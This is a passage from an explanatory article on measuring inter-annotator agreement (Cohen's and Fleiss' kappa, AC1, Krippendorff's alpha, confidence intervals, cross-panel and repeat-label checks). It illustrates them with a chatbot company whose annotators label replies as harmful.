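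The value is negative because the 60 dissenting votes were all on different prompts. No two judges agreed that a prompt asked for information, and random voting would have produced more agreement on that label. Young and Moody call kappa uninformative here and recommend reporting observed agreement instead. Observed agreement is a fair summary if the collection contains only requests for code, since the judges then made 60 scattered mistakes in 800 labels. But we can't tell from the votes whether the judges would have recognised a request for information if there had been one.

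In three other collections, which mixed both kinds of prompt, the same judges had kappas between 0.66 and 0.91, and pooling all the collections gave a kappa of 0.77. In four collections that were almost entirely requests for code, kappa was between −0.08 and −0.01. So the judges can tell the two kinds apart, and the near-zero values came from collections with too few other prompts to test this. A company with several sources of replies could make the same check, though a pooled kappa may partly reflect annotators' ability to tell the sources apart.

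In another case, the low kappa was a better guide than the high raw agreement. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of a marketing company, examines why AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic fail to recommend particular brands. It sorts each failure into one of three stages, the most common being that the brand never came up. In 7,763 cases where neither company's models recommended the brand, the stage was the same 95.1% of the time. Chance agreement was 93.0%, and kappa was 0.29. Almost all of the agreement came from cases where the brand never came up with either company's models. In the 450 cases where at least one company's models failed at a less common stage, the stages matched only 14.9% of the time.

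Sometimes agreement on the common label is itself the finding. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) asked two people to compare 100 pairs of AI answers in which one answer was only slightly more specific than the other. The two agreed on 96 pairs (PABAK 0.920, AC1 0.958), but both preferred the more specific answer in only one. These figures fit a table with one shared preference, four disputed pairs and 95 pairs where neither person preferred the more specific answer, which gives a positive agreement of 0.33. Zhao, Wang and Chen interpret this result as a sign that the difference was too small for people to see reliably. The high agreement is good evidence for that conclusion, but it would be poor evidence that the annotators could pick out the better answer.

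### Reporting each label separately

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own solution to the paradoxes, in 1990, was to report positive and negative agreement separately, much as doctors report a test's sensitivity and specificity. In the rare-label table, positive agreement is 0.29 and negative agreement is 0.95, so the company can see that its annotators agree about harmless replies but seldom about harmful ones. It can't see this from kappa (0.23) or AC1 (0.89).

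Positive agreement includes some chance agreement. Two annotators who each marked 7% of replies harmful at random would have a positive agreement of about 0.07. Correcting 0.29 for this gives (0.286 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07), or 0.23, which equals kappa. Correcting negative agreement for chance also gives 0.23. Because the correction removes the difference between the two labels, it is better to report positive and negative agreement uncorrected, with kappa beside them.

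The calculation extends to larger panels. Positive agreement compares each "harmful" label with the other annotators' labels for the same reply, and is the share of those comparisons in which the other label is also "harmful". In the earlier example of three annotators and ten replies, positive agreement is 12/18, or 0.67, and negative agreement is 36/42, or 0.86. Their sum minus one is 0.524, the same as Fleiss' kappa.

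A common compromise is to report raw agreement alongside a chance-corrected coefficient. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does this for AI judges because some safety questions get a nearly universal "no". Readers can then see that a low kappa doesn't come from constant disagreement. But the balanced, rare-label and unmatched tables all have the same raw agreement, so raw agreement doesn't show which label the judges agreed on.

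Positive agreement is undefined if nobody uses the label. Like kappa, it falls as the label becomes rarer, and for a rare label it depends on very few replies. In the rare-label table, replacing one disagreement with a shared "harmful" label would raise it from 0.29 to 0.40. The company should therefore also report the four counts and how it chose the replies. Readers can then calculate every coefficient in this dispute and see how many harmful replies each is based on.

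## Judging whether an agreement value is high enough

If the chatbot company drew another 100 replies and gave them to the same annotators, it would get a slightly different kappa, so it needs to know how precise the value is before deciding whether it is high enough.

### Sampling error

The textbook chapter *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a simple standard error for large samples:

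standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / n) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here n is the number of replies. Kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the data. The balanced and rare-label tables in the previous section both had 100 replies and 90% agreement, but their intervals are very different:

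| | Balanced table | Rare-label table |
|---|---|---|
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Standard error of kappa | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Kappa with 95% interval | 0.80 ± 0.12 | 0.23 ± 0.45 |
| Range | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.22 to 0.68 |

Observed agreement has a standard error of three percentage points in both tables. Calculating kappa divides that error by the gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement, which is 50 points in the balanced table and only 13 in the rare-label table, so kappa is much less certain there.

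According to the chapter, the formula is adequate if the numbers of agreements and disagreements both exceed about five. Both tables meet this condition, with 90 agreements and 10 disagreements, although the rare-label table has only two replies that both annotators marked harmful. The formula also treats expected agreement as known exactly, although it is estimated from the same labels. A longer formula that allows for this leaves the interval for the balanced table at ±0.12 and narrows the one for the rare-label table to about ±0.32. With that narrower interval, the annotators' true kappa could still be zero or above 0.5. For an interval of ±0.10, the company would need about 140 replies if the labels were balanced and more than 1,000 if harmful replies were this rare.

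The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty without such a formula. A computer draws 100 replies at random from the company's 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the coefficient from all the labels on the drawn replies and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the rare-label table, about 13% of the samples would include neither of the two replies that both annotators called "harmful", and kappa would then be zero or negative. If several replies come from one conversation, the computer should draw whole conversations, because replies in the same conversation tend to be alike.

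Krippendorff recommends the bootstrap for alpha because alpha's distribution is unknown, and Hayes and Krippendorff provide software for it. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends the bootstrap for Fleiss' kappa.

Resampling replies shows how the result would vary with other replies but the same annotators. It doesn't show how the result would vary with other annotators, which may be far more. In *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021), panels in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur judged the emotions on faces in the same videos, using the same platform and labelling form. For "contemplation", kappa was 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, so the difference came from the annotators. A bootstrap over videos in any one city would not have shown this difference.

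If the company has a large panel, it can resample annotators along with replies. When the same annotator is drawn twice, it should leave out comparisons between the two copies, since these always match. Two or three annotators are too few to resample, so it is better to report kappa for each pair. Even a large panel only represents people like its members, so resampling annotators in Mexico City would not have predicted the result in Kuala Lumpur.

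Many studies report only a test of whether kappa is greater than zero. In one of the chapter's examples, ten observers watched recorded discussions between people with anorexia and their families, and classified 40 statements as made in the role of an adult, a parent or a child. Fleiss' kappa was 0.43, nearly 20 standard errors above zero. This shows that the observers weren't labelling at random, which was already unlikely. In a large enough sample, even slight agreement beyond chance is statistically significant. With 10,000 replies and two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.03 is three standard errors above zero, although the annotators match on only 51.5% of replies. The lower end of the confidence interval is more useful because it shows how poor the agreement might be.

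### Where the thresholds came from

Most researchers judge kappa against a graded scale. The best-known scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, and the statistician Douglas Altman later adapted it.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect | Very good |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
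| Above 0.40, up to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Above 0.20, up to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| From 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| Below 0 | Poor | (no grade) |

Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients, which gives kappas of 0.21 and 0.30. Both values count as "fair", although the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients.

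Language researchers mostly use stricter thresholds from content analysis, 0.667 and 0.80. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 to a remark that Krippendorff made in 1980. He observed that correlations between two hand-labelled variables "tend to be insignificant" when their reliability is below 0.8. This happens because random labelling errors weaken correlations, as a formula from the psychologist Charles Spearman shows:

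observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first variable × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation is 0.30 and both variables have a reliability of 0.80, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.24. If both reliabilities are 0.40, they will observe about 0.12 and may well miss the relationship. The 0.80 threshold therefore makes sense for studies that correlate hand-labelled variables, though researchers could also detect a weaker correlation by using a larger sample.

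Carletta introduced both thresholds to language research in 1996, reporting that content analysts considered values above 0.8 good and allowed tentative conclusions for values between 0.67 and 0.8. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff had been much more hesitant about the lower figure, and by 2004 he called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers, however, generally consider values above 0.4 adequate.

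### Why thresholds don't transfer

A single grade doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is because of sampling error. The simple interval for the rare-label table runs from −0.22 to 0.68, which covers five of Landis and Koch's six grades. The problem also occurs when labels are not rare. In another example from the textbook chapter, 94 schoolchildren reported in a questionnaire and again in an interview whether they had ever smoked. Kappa was 0.80 with an interval from 0.67 to 0.93, so the true value could lie anywhere from Krippendorff's lower threshold to well above his upper one.

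The grade also depends on which coefficient is used. In the rare-label table, Cohen's kappa is 0.23 ("fair") and AC1 is 0.89, which would be "almost perfect" on the same scale. James notes that psychologists and medical researchers often require more than 0.75 for the intraclass correlation, while measures for marked passages have no accepted scale. The coefficient for equally skilled annotators can also fall from 0.72 to 0.13 simply because harmful replies become rarer.

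Some tasks also require more interpretation than others. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which agreement on the toxicity of online comments ranged from 0.2 to 0.4, and agreement on users' preferences was typically between 0.3 and 0.5. Nearly all research on these questions would fall short of the usual thresholds. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) lists values that education researchers have accepted. In one protocol for observing students' behaviour and emotions, new observers earn certification by reaching a kappa of 0.6 with a trainer. Among people scoring trainee tutors' written answers, kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.93.

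A low kappa can come from how a study matches up the annotators' labels. In a study of classroom videos that Thomas and colleagues cite, raw agreement on the type of activity often exceeded 90%, but kappa was low. The researchers attributed this to small differences in when each annotator marked an activity as starting or ending. The chatbot company could have the same problem if its annotators had to mark the exact sentence where a conversation turns harmful.

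The company still needs a threshold, which it has to work out from what it plans to do with the labels. Krippendorff, whom Reidsma and Carletta quote, advises testing reliability for the "distinctions that matter" and running experiments on how unreliable labels affect the conclusions. Suppose the company wants to know whether an update cut the harm rate from 10% to 8%, and it has one panel label the old replies and another the new ones. If two such panels would report rates of 7% and 11% for the same replies, the company can't tell from the labels whether the update worked, whatever the kappa. If one panel labels both sets in mixed order, a difference in strictness between panels no longer matters, and the same instructions may be good enough.

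### Comparing agreement with a second panel's

Wong and colleagues propose comparing a panel's agreement with that of a second panel that labels the same items, instead of using a fixed scale. Because the items are the same, differences in item difficulty or label prevalence can't explain a gap between the panels. Their data consist of four million judgments of facial expressions, covering 31 emotions, from panels in three cities.

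Similar agreement within two panels doesn't mean that the panels agree with each other, so Wong and colleagues also define a cross-kappa. It uses only pairs of labels in which one comes from each panel:

cross-kappa = 1 − observed disagreement between panels / expected disagreement between panels

Cross-kappa compares observed disagreement, averaged over pairs of labels for the same item, with expected disagreement, averaged over pairs of labels for any two items. If each panel has one annotator and the labels are unordered, it is the same as Cohen's kappa. Cross-kappa can be low because the two panels judge items differently or because annotators within each panel disagree. To separate these causes, Wong and colleagues adapt Spearman's formula and divide cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two panels' own kappas. A result near 1 means that the panels agree with each other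 about as well as they agree among themselves.

| Emotion | Panels | Kappa within each panel | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

Annotators in Mexico City agree moderately with each other about sadness, and they also agree moderately with annotators in Budapest. Agreement about contentment is also moderate or better within each city, but annotators from Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agree with each other no more often than chance. People in each city apparently share an idea of what a contented face looks like, but that idea differs between the two cities. A team with only the Mexico City panel would have had no reason to treat its contentment labels differently from its sadness labels.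 Both panels label awe very inconsistently, but much of the small consistent part of their labels is the same.

The chatbot company could use this to check crowd workers against a panel it trusts, such as people who know its content policy well. At least two trusted annotators would label a random subset of the replies, and the company would then compare agreement within each panel and between the two. Wong and colleagues suggest that much higher agreement among the crowd than in the trusted panel may be a sign of collusion or oversimplified instructions. Much lower agreement may come from unclear instructions, poorly qualified annotators or a more varied group of people. If agreement within the two panels is similar and the normalised figure is high, the crowd is labelling much as the trusted panel would.

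Unlike scoring the crowd against the trusted panel's labels as if they were correct, this allows for the trusted panel's own inconsistency. But the standard is still relative, so if the trusted panel misreads the policy and the crowd copies the mistake, every figure will look good. A second panel also costs money, and the normalised figure becomes unstable when both panels' kappas are near zero, because it divides one small number by another. Wong and colleagues had not yet worked out confidence intervals for the new measures or tested how they behave when one label is very rare, as it is for the company.

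### One annotator or the average of several

The agreement figures so far describe how consistent individual annotators are with one another, but many teams never use individual labels. If the company asks nine people to score each reply's harm from 0 to 100 and keeps only the mean, it needs to know whether another nine people would produce a similar mean.

Averaging helps because the annotators' individual deviations partly cancel. Suppose real differences between replies account for a quarter of the variance in single scores, and individual deviations for the other three quarters. The reliability of a single score, as measured by the intraclass correlation, is then 0.25. Averaging nine independent scores divides the variance from individual deviations by nine, from three parts to a third of a part, while the differences between replies still contribute one part. The reliability of the mean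 is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result for any number of annotators, k:

reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the reliability r of one annotator's score is 0.25, averaging the scores of three annotators raises it to 0.50, nine to 0.75 and 27 to 0.90, so each improvement requires adding more annotators than the last.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested this on WordSim-353, a widely used set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had scored for similarity. Researchers use only the mean scores from this set. Wong and Paritosh collected 13 new scores per pair, twice, and compared the two collections. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.574 between single scores but 0.940 between the means of 13 scores. The Spearman-Brown formula, calculated from only two scores per pair, predicted the results well. Anyone who applied the usual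 thresholds to 0.574 would have rejected data whose means were highly reproducible.

The formula applies to means of numerical scores. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, such as a vote between "harmful" and "not harmful". They recommend having two separate panels label the same replies, then calculating an ordinary agreement coefficient between the two sets of majority labels. They call the reliability of pooled labels k-rater reliability. Without a second panel, a team can simulate one by resampling the labels within each item, which works best with about 20 or more labels per item.

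Wong and Paritosh acknowledge that some readers may be uneasy about raising reliability by adding annotators instead of improving the instructions. They recommend reporting both the single-annotator figure, which describes the labelling process, and the k-rater figure, which describes the data that people will use. They leave open whether the usual grades should apply to the k-rater figure. The mean of nine annotators' labels can have a reliability of 0.75 even if the nine disagreed, and averaging does not remove a mistake they all share.

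### Agreement and machine learning

If the company uses the labels to train a classifier, kappa is a poor guide to how well the training will go. Reidsma and Carletta showed this with simulations in which they knew the correct labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature that a classifier could use to predict which of five labels was correct. They then added errors to the labels to imitate annotators' mistakes, at 200 levels of agreement from a kappa of 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000, first against the labels with errors, as a real team would have to do, and then against the correct ones.

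When the annotators' errors were random, the network largely ignored them, even at very low kappas. It was actually more accurate than it appeared, because the test labels counted some of its correct answers as wrong. (Agreement between annotators is therefore not a strict ceiling on how accurate a model can be.)

The results were very different when the annotators overused the rarest of the five labels. The network learned to overuse it too, and it looked more accurate than it was because the test labels had the same fault. This happened below a kappa of about 0.55 when the feature was a very strong predictor of the correct label. With a moderate or strong predictor, it happened at kappa values that many researchers consider tolerable, and with a weak one it could happen even above 0.8.

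In the company's case, an annotator who mislabels a few replies at random does little damage if there are enough labels, but one who marks every mention of drugs as harmful teaches the classifier to do the same, and these errors would count as correct in a test on that annotator's labels. The simulation is much simpler than real text, with a single feature and one kind of error at a time, though Reidsma and Carletta report that changing the dataset size or using alpha instead of kappa did not markedly change the pattern.

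They suggest checking for patterned errors by looking only at the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether their labels are related. If they are, the disagreements contain a pattern that a model could learn. The test needs at least three possible labels. With only "harmful" and "not harmful", two annotators who disagree always give opposite labels, so the test can't distinguish a pattern from noise. The company would instead have to check whether one annotator gave most of the extra "harmful" labels, or whether the disputed replies share a topic.

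Artstein and Poesio accept that agreement doesn't predict success in machine learning but say that this was never its purpose. Reliability studies test whether the labels capture something real, which a model's success doesn't show because a model can also learn meaningless patterns. This is a fair defence of measuring agreement, but not of treating a kappa of 0.80 as proof that training data are sound.

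### Agreement as a gatekeeper

Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, object to using agreement as the main test of labelled data. They work on educational AI, where annotators judge things like the quality of a tutor's advice. One experienced teacher may see a hint as good support while another thinks it gives the answer away. Requiring a set kappa gives a team a reason to choose shallow definitions that are easy to agree on. Defining engagement as raising a hand, an example from the 2026 paper, would produce high agreement but miss every student who is quietly paying attention. Teams may also discuss disagreements until kappa reaches 0.80, which removes legitimate differences of opinion from the data.

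The 2025 paper describes several other ways to evaluate labels, but some of its evidence for them consists of agreement figures. In one study, people chose the better of two student answers instead of grading each separately, and alpha rose from 0.66 to 0.80. In another, experts discussed their disagreements, and Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851. The 0.851 figure reflects agreement after discussion, so it doesn't measure reliability.

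Two other proposals compare labels with something outside the panel. The first checks whether the labels predict a related result. In a study of 88 trainee tutors, scores on multiple-choice questions correlated at 0.42 with human grades for written answers on the same skills, and at 0.48 with grades from LearnLM, a Google language model. This suggests the model's grades were about as useful as the human ones, though the difference between the correlations means little with only 88 people. The 2026 paper adds that a label can predict the right result for the wrong reason. If annotators mistake frustration for confusion, their labels may still predict poor performance, because the two often occur together.

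The other is to build a system on the labels and see whether it helps. Tutors who used Tutor CoPilot, an AI assistant modelled on expert teaching strategies, asked more guiding questions, and their students mastered more material. But the study did not link particular strategies to learning gains, so it can't show whether the labels for each strategy were right.

The main argument for requiring some level of agreement is that a labelling scheme nobody can reproduce measures nothing. Artstein and Poesio call an acceptable level of agreement a baseline requirement, because the annotators are the measuring instrument. Low reliability also makes it harder to show that labels predict anything. By Spearman's formula, if labels have a reliability of 0.25 and their errors are random, their correlation with any outcome can't exceed √0.25, or 0.50, even if the scheme is perfectly valid. Wong and colleagues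 worry that teams that stop reporting reliability will rely on worse measures, such as raw percentage agreement or accuracy against the majority label.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Thomas and colleagues want to supplement agreement figures rather than abolish them, and the 2026 paper accepts that persistently low agreement is a clear risk when a project needs estimates that hold for other annotators. It also points out that some labels may still be useful when kappa is low. If annotators from different backgrounds agree on a few examples of good teaching, those examples may be unusually clear and worth showing to trainees.

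The defensible requirement is that whatever the company uses be reproducible. If it enforces a policy with single labels, individual annotators need to agree closely. If it reports the average opinion of its users, another panel should produce a similar average, even if people within each panel disagree a good deal. A kappa above 0.80 does not settle whether the labels mean what the company thinks they mean in either case.

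### What to report

Readers can judge an agreement figure for themselves if the company reports:

- the exact name of the coefficient, with any weights or distances, and the observed agreement;
- the table of counts, or for larger panels the votes on each item, so that readers can see how common each label is;
- how many items the annotators labelled in common, and how the company chose them;
- how many annotators there were, how the company recruited and trained them, and whether they worked alone;
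- a 95% confidence interval, and whether the resampling covered items, annotators or both;
- the reliability of a single annotator and, if the company pools labels, of the pooled label;
- what the company will use the labels for, and why this much agreement is enough for it.

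## Finding out why annotators disagree

If kappa is lower than the chatbot company hoped, the right response depends on why the annotators disagree. Rewriting the instructions won't help if one annotator is careless, and neither new instructions nor new annotators will resolve a real disagreement about harm. The company can't tell the cause from kappa alone, because very different patterns of disagreement can produce the same value.

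Suppose annotators A, B, C and D each label the same 300 replies as harmful or not harmful. In one version of the study, A and B mark 60 replies harmful that C and D mark not harmful, and all four agree on the rest. In the other version, one annotator disagrees with the other three on 80 replies. Each annotator is the dissenter on 20 of those replies, and half of the dissenting labels are "harmful".

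| | Two camps | Lone dissents |
|---|---|---|
| All four "harmful" | 60 | 50 |
| Two against two | 60 | 0 |
| Three against one | 0 | 80 |
| All four "not harmful" | 180 | 170 |
| Share of labels that are "harmful" | 30% | 30% |
| Observed agreement | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Two of the panel's six pairs of annotators agree when it splits evenly, and three agree when there is one dissenter. So 60 even splits lower observed agreement as much as 80 lone dissents do. But a majority vote would settle every reply with a lone dissenter and none of the even splits. The two camps in the even splits seem to differ over what counts as harm, while the lone dissents look like scattered mistakes. Six checks help to tell such patterns apart, and the first five use records the company should already have.

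### Labels and kinds of reply

The company can start by calculating agreement for each label and tabulating which labels the annotators confuse. With only two labels, this doesn't distinguish the camps from the slips, since positive agreement is 0.78 and negative agreement is 0.90 in both versions. It is more useful with three or more labels. If A often chooses "borderline" where B chooses "harmful", but rarely the reverse, they probably have different thresholds. If the disagreements go both ways, the boundary between the two labels is probably unclear.

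*CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that work on software with a visual interface, had two reviewers label the same 32 records of agents at work. They agreed on every record about whether the agent had looked at the relevant part of the interface. They agreed less about stages such as interpretation and diagnosis, and many of those disagreements were between "not observed" and "unknown". In those cases, the reviewers may have seen the same thing in the record and differed only over whether missing evidence counts as absence. Adding one sentence to the instructions could settle that.

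A low value in such a breakdown may only mean that a label is rare. In Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026), *Exposía*, pairs of instructors graded students' research proposals, and the students' reviews of one another's proposals, on dozens of criteria. For "additional points" in the reviews, alpha was −0.01 but weighted agreement was 0.98. For the methodology of the proposals, alpha was 0.18 and weighted agreement was 0.62. Of these two low alphas, only the one for methodology reflects frequent disagreement between the instructors.

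Agreement can also differ between kinds of material. Artstein's *Inter-annotator Agreement* (2017) describes four annotators who rated how coherent a computer character's replies were, from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786 overall, 0.794 for direct answers and 0.097 for evasive ones, which made up half of the data. The overall figure was high because the annotators agreed that evasive replies were generally less coherent than direct ones, but they could not reliably rank the evasive replies against each other. Artstein compares this to people who can't rank a group of elephants by weight, or a group of mice, but agree almost perfectly on a mixed group. The company's annotators might similarly agree that replies about self-harm are worse than replies about cooking, but disagree about which self-harm replies are harmful.

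### Individual annotators

The next check is how often each annotator uses each label. In the two-camp version, A and B mark 40% of replies harmful and C and D mark 20%, which suggests that the two pairs have different thresholds. In the other version, everybody marks 30%. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists disagreed about an AI system's replies on mental health. Their ratings differed consistently in one direction, by up to 1.69 points on five-point scales, a gap that random slips would not produce.

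Annotators who mark replies harmful equally often can still split into groups with different standards. If A and B were stricter about 30 replies on medicine, and C and D about 30 on religion, all four would mark 30% of replies harmful and kappa would still be 0.68.

Comparing the annotators in pairs would reveal those camps. A and B agree on every reply, as do C and D, but pairs from different camps agree on only 80%. If the slips were evenly spread, every pair would agree on 86.7%. Kappa would also be 0.68 if D made all 80 of the lone dissents. D would then agree with each of the others on 73% of replies, and the others would agree with one another on every reply.

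In a real example from Artstein, five annotators judged computer-generated sentences. Alpha for all five was 0.708. Of the 26 possible groups of two or more, the 11 with the lowest alphas all included annotator E. Artstein warns that this doesn't make E worse than the others. In another study, annotators read doctors' notes and judged how likely the notes suggested a diagnosis was. Annotators with medical training took phrases like "possible early pneumonia" to express a greater likelihood than lay annotators did, and were probably closer to what the doctors meant. If a panel had included one doctor and otherwise only lay people, the doctor would have appeared to be the source of the disagreement.

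Evidence of carelessness should therefore come from something other than disagreement. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. They removed 19 of these people for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. To find people who rushed, they counted how often each person took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the two-minute median time. Another method is to plant items with an obvious answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar pairs of AI responses were and included some identical pairs.

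Timestamps can also reveal suspiciously high agreement. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all annotators labelled within a minute of one another, and 33 points lower for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The paper treats the long gaps as the problem and links them to academic pressure on the annotators. But one would also expect a kappa of 0.98 on sentiment if the annotators sat together and compared answers, so a company that sees such a score should ask whether they did.

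### Individual replies

Counting how the panel splits on each reply helps separate slips from ambiguity. If each annotator mislabelled about 9% of the 300 replies at random, the panel would produce about 80 lone dissents and 11 even splits. Random slips would almost never produce 60 even splits and no lone dissents.

Unclear replies produce a different pattern. If the four annotators were in effect tossing coins on a reply, they would split three to one with probability 1/2 and two to two with probability 3/8. In the even splits, A would side with B on some replies, with C on others and with D on the rest, whereas in the two-camp version the pairs are always the same.

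Finding out why annotators disagree takes more than two of them, because with two, every disagreement looks the same. Asking annotators to flag unclear items is also not enough. Artstein cites a study in which 18 annotators worked on one text and could mark passages as ambiguous. Their systematic disagreements revealed many more ambiguous passages than they had marked.

The company should then read the disputed replies and look for what they share. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* automates part of this. It uses a list of 483 concepts that may occur in a text, such as ammunition, to learn a simple rule for each annotator that predicts which texts they will call unsafe. The rules predicted the labels of language models with more than 80% accuracy. In the two-camp version, a concept like "medication" might appear in the rules for A and B but not in those for C and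 D. The paper uses this method rather than asking annotators for their reasons, since people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. A rule that predicts someone's labels may not be the reason for them, so the company should use the rules to decide what to ask A and C about.

### Groups of annotators

If annotators disagree because their backgrounds differ, people in the same group should agree with one another more than they agree with outsiders. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested this on the DICES conversations, using the 104 annotators who remained after the quality checks. They measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha and agreement with everyone else with Wong and colleagues' cross-kappa, then divided the first by the second. A ratio above 1 means that the group's members agree more with one another than with everyone else.

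To check whether a ratio could have arisen by chance, the researchers shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators many times and recalculated the ratio each time. If the shuffled groups often gave equally extreme ratios, the original ratio was little evidence that agreement was related to demographics.

| Group | People | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everybody else | Ratio |
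|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |

Neither age nor gender made a significant difference on its own, but combinations of race and gender did. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one for the whole panel, so a panel with more white men would have rated the chatbot as safer. Asian women agreed with people outside their group more than with one another, which suggests that they don't share a common view of safety.

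These differences are small compared with the disagreement within every group. Even Latine women, the most cohesive group, had an alpha of only 0.238. The groups are also small, and only one ratio in the table, the one for White men, remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

The relevant groups depend on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed the offensiveness ratings that more than 4,000 people in 21 countries gave to social media posts. Region and age both mattered a good deal, with ratios of 1.31 for North America and 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) found that agreement between English-speaking countries was 2.62 standard deviations below the average for randomly formed groups of annotators. But in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose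 between courses of action in everyday scenarios, and their leanings were consistent across all the demographic groups recorded. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) summarises other work in which individual behaviour or moral values predicted safety labels better than broad demographics did, but it still treats demographics as a useful substitute because asking everybody about their values is expensive.

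Experts and lay people can also differ as groups. In DICES, a safety expert's label differed from the majority's in 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of conversations, while the reverse was true in only 4%. This imbalance suggests that the experts, who came from the team that writes the guidelines, applied a stricter standard.

The chatbot company can't run this check on four annotators. If A and B are nurses and C and D are not, the camps match the professions exactly. But four people can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a match would happen by luck one time in three.

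### The same annotator, twice

The last check is to have annotators label some replies again, long enough after the first time that they don't remember their answers. Suppose A would call a certain reply harmful with probability p, and B with probability q. A's two labels for it differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and B's with probability 2q(1 − q). A and B disagree with each other with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which can also be written as:

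disagreement between A and B = average of A's and B's disagreement with themselves + (p − q)²

On average over all replies, only the disagreement between annotators that exceeds their disagreement with themselves comes from a difference between them. In the version with lone dissents, any two annotators disagree on 13% of replies. If those dissents are random slips, each annotator should also contradict about 13% of their own earlier labels. In the two-camp version, A and C disagree on 20% of replies, but if each holds a settled view, they will contradict almost none of their own earlier labels.

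Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, proposed using repeat labels in this way, and set out what each combination probably means:

| | Annotators repeat their own labels | Annotators change their own labels |
|---|---|---|
| **They agree with one another** | Straightforward task | Systematic errors, or values that have changed |
| **They disagree with one another** | Different views | Ambiguous or difficult items, or poor work |

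Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers label the same items twice, two weeks apart, in four tasks that included spotting offensive language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Across the four tasks, the workers gave an item a different label the second time in about 25% of cases. By the formula above, two people with identical leanings and this much inconsistency would disagree on about a quarter of the items. Without the repeat labels, a team could easily mistake this disagreement for a difference of opinion.

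Abercrombie and colleagues also searched for language-processing papers with repeat labels and found only 56, more than half of them on machine translation. Most papers collected the repeats in the same session, when people may remember their first labels, and 15 gave too little information to work out the interval between labels. Two studies that varied the interval found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

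The table is a rough guide, and its "different views" cell can also contain mistakes, because an annotator who misread the policy will misread it the same way two weeks later. Only talking to the annotator or checking their labels against the written rules can show whether they hold a different view or are repeating a mistake.

Labels can also be unstable without the work being poor. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels. The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels. The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity can't be the reason. One reader is too few to support a general rule, but the result contrasts sharply with *Correction as Annotation*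 (2026), in which a single annotator marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents. When the same word sequences recurred weeks or months later, the annotator repeated more than 99% of the decisions. According to the paper, recurring phrases are the easiest material to label consistently.

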